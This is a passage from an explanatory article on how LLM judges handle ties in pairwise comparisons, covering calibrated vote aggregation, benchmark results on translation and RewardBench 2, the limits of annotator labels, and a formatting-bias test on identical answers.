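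(P(A) − a)² + (P(B) − b)²,

where a is 1 if people prefer A, b is 1 if they prefer B, and both are 0 for a tie. On a human tie, a judge scores 0 if it is certain of a tie, 0.5 if it gives each response a probability of one half, and 1 if it is certain of a winner. The score can evaluate any judge that returns three probabilities. The final verdict is the response with a probability above one half, or a tie if neither has one. This rule minimizes the expected error when choosing the wrong winner counts twice as much as mistaking a win for a tie or the reverse.

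Dadkhahi and colleagues tested the method on translations and on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model benchmark. They fitted it on 5% of each dataset and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows three-way accuracy for some of the tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Task | Majority, 4 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes |
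|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 0.515 | 0.539 | 0.583 | 0.607 |
| Factuality | 0.450 | 0.424 | 0.536 | 0.566 |
| Math | 0.658 | 0.635 | 0.709 | 0.723 |
| Ties | 0.844 | 0.842 | 0.905 | 0.918 |

Extra votes slightly reduced the accuracy of majority voting on the three RewardBench 2 tasks but improved the calibrated method. On the translation task, the calibrated judge with 12 votes agreed with the consensus of the other human raters more often than seven of eight individual raters did, but it had an advantage because it was fitted to labeled examples from the same dataset. The main results are for final verdicts, so they don't show whether the probabilities are calibrated or rank verdicts well enough for selective evaluation.

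Using several different judges instead of repeated votes from one does not easily replace human labels. In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight judges choosing among A, B and tie scored below a single Qwen3-8B judge trained on human preferences.

### Limits of the available labels

Few benchmarks have several annotators per pair, so vote shares are hard to measure. This matters less for ECE, because single votes from many pairs can estimate the average share in a bin. Those votes can't show errors on individual pairs, though, because the errors can cancel within a bin. For training, the results of Li and colleagues suggest that one vote each on many pairs can work better than ten votes each on fewer pairs, although their comparison also changed the training method.

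Differences in what counts as a tie are harder to fix. Landesberg told the judge to answer "tie" only if two responses were "truly indistinguishable in quality", while annotators elsewhere may call a tie when the difference is too small to matter. In RewardBench 2, Dadkhahi and colleagues labeled a pair as a tie if both responses were acceptable or both were unacceptable, even though one wrong answer can be worse than another. A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still have low recall on these tie labels.

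Calibration on the target dataset can partly correct for this. The vote-calibration method's error fell quickly over the first 60 to 80 labeled pairs and hardly changed after 100. But parameters fitted on translation usually transferred poorly to RewardBench 2, and vice versa, so each new definition of a tie may need its own labels.

Researchers can also construct pairs that are equal by design. Zhao and colleagues copied answers to 200 questions and added citation-like formatting to the copies without changing their content. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the formatted copy 85.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 50.9% of the time. The correct label for these pairs doesn't depend on annotators' instructions, but the pairs test only one kind of equality.

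P(A) = 0.5 is correct both when half the annotators strongly prefer a short answer and half a detailed one, and when all of them find the answers interchangeable. Recording separate vote shares for A, B and ties distinguishes these cases, since the first is 50% A, 50% B and no ties, while the second is 100% ties. Forced-choice datasets would need new labels that allow ties.
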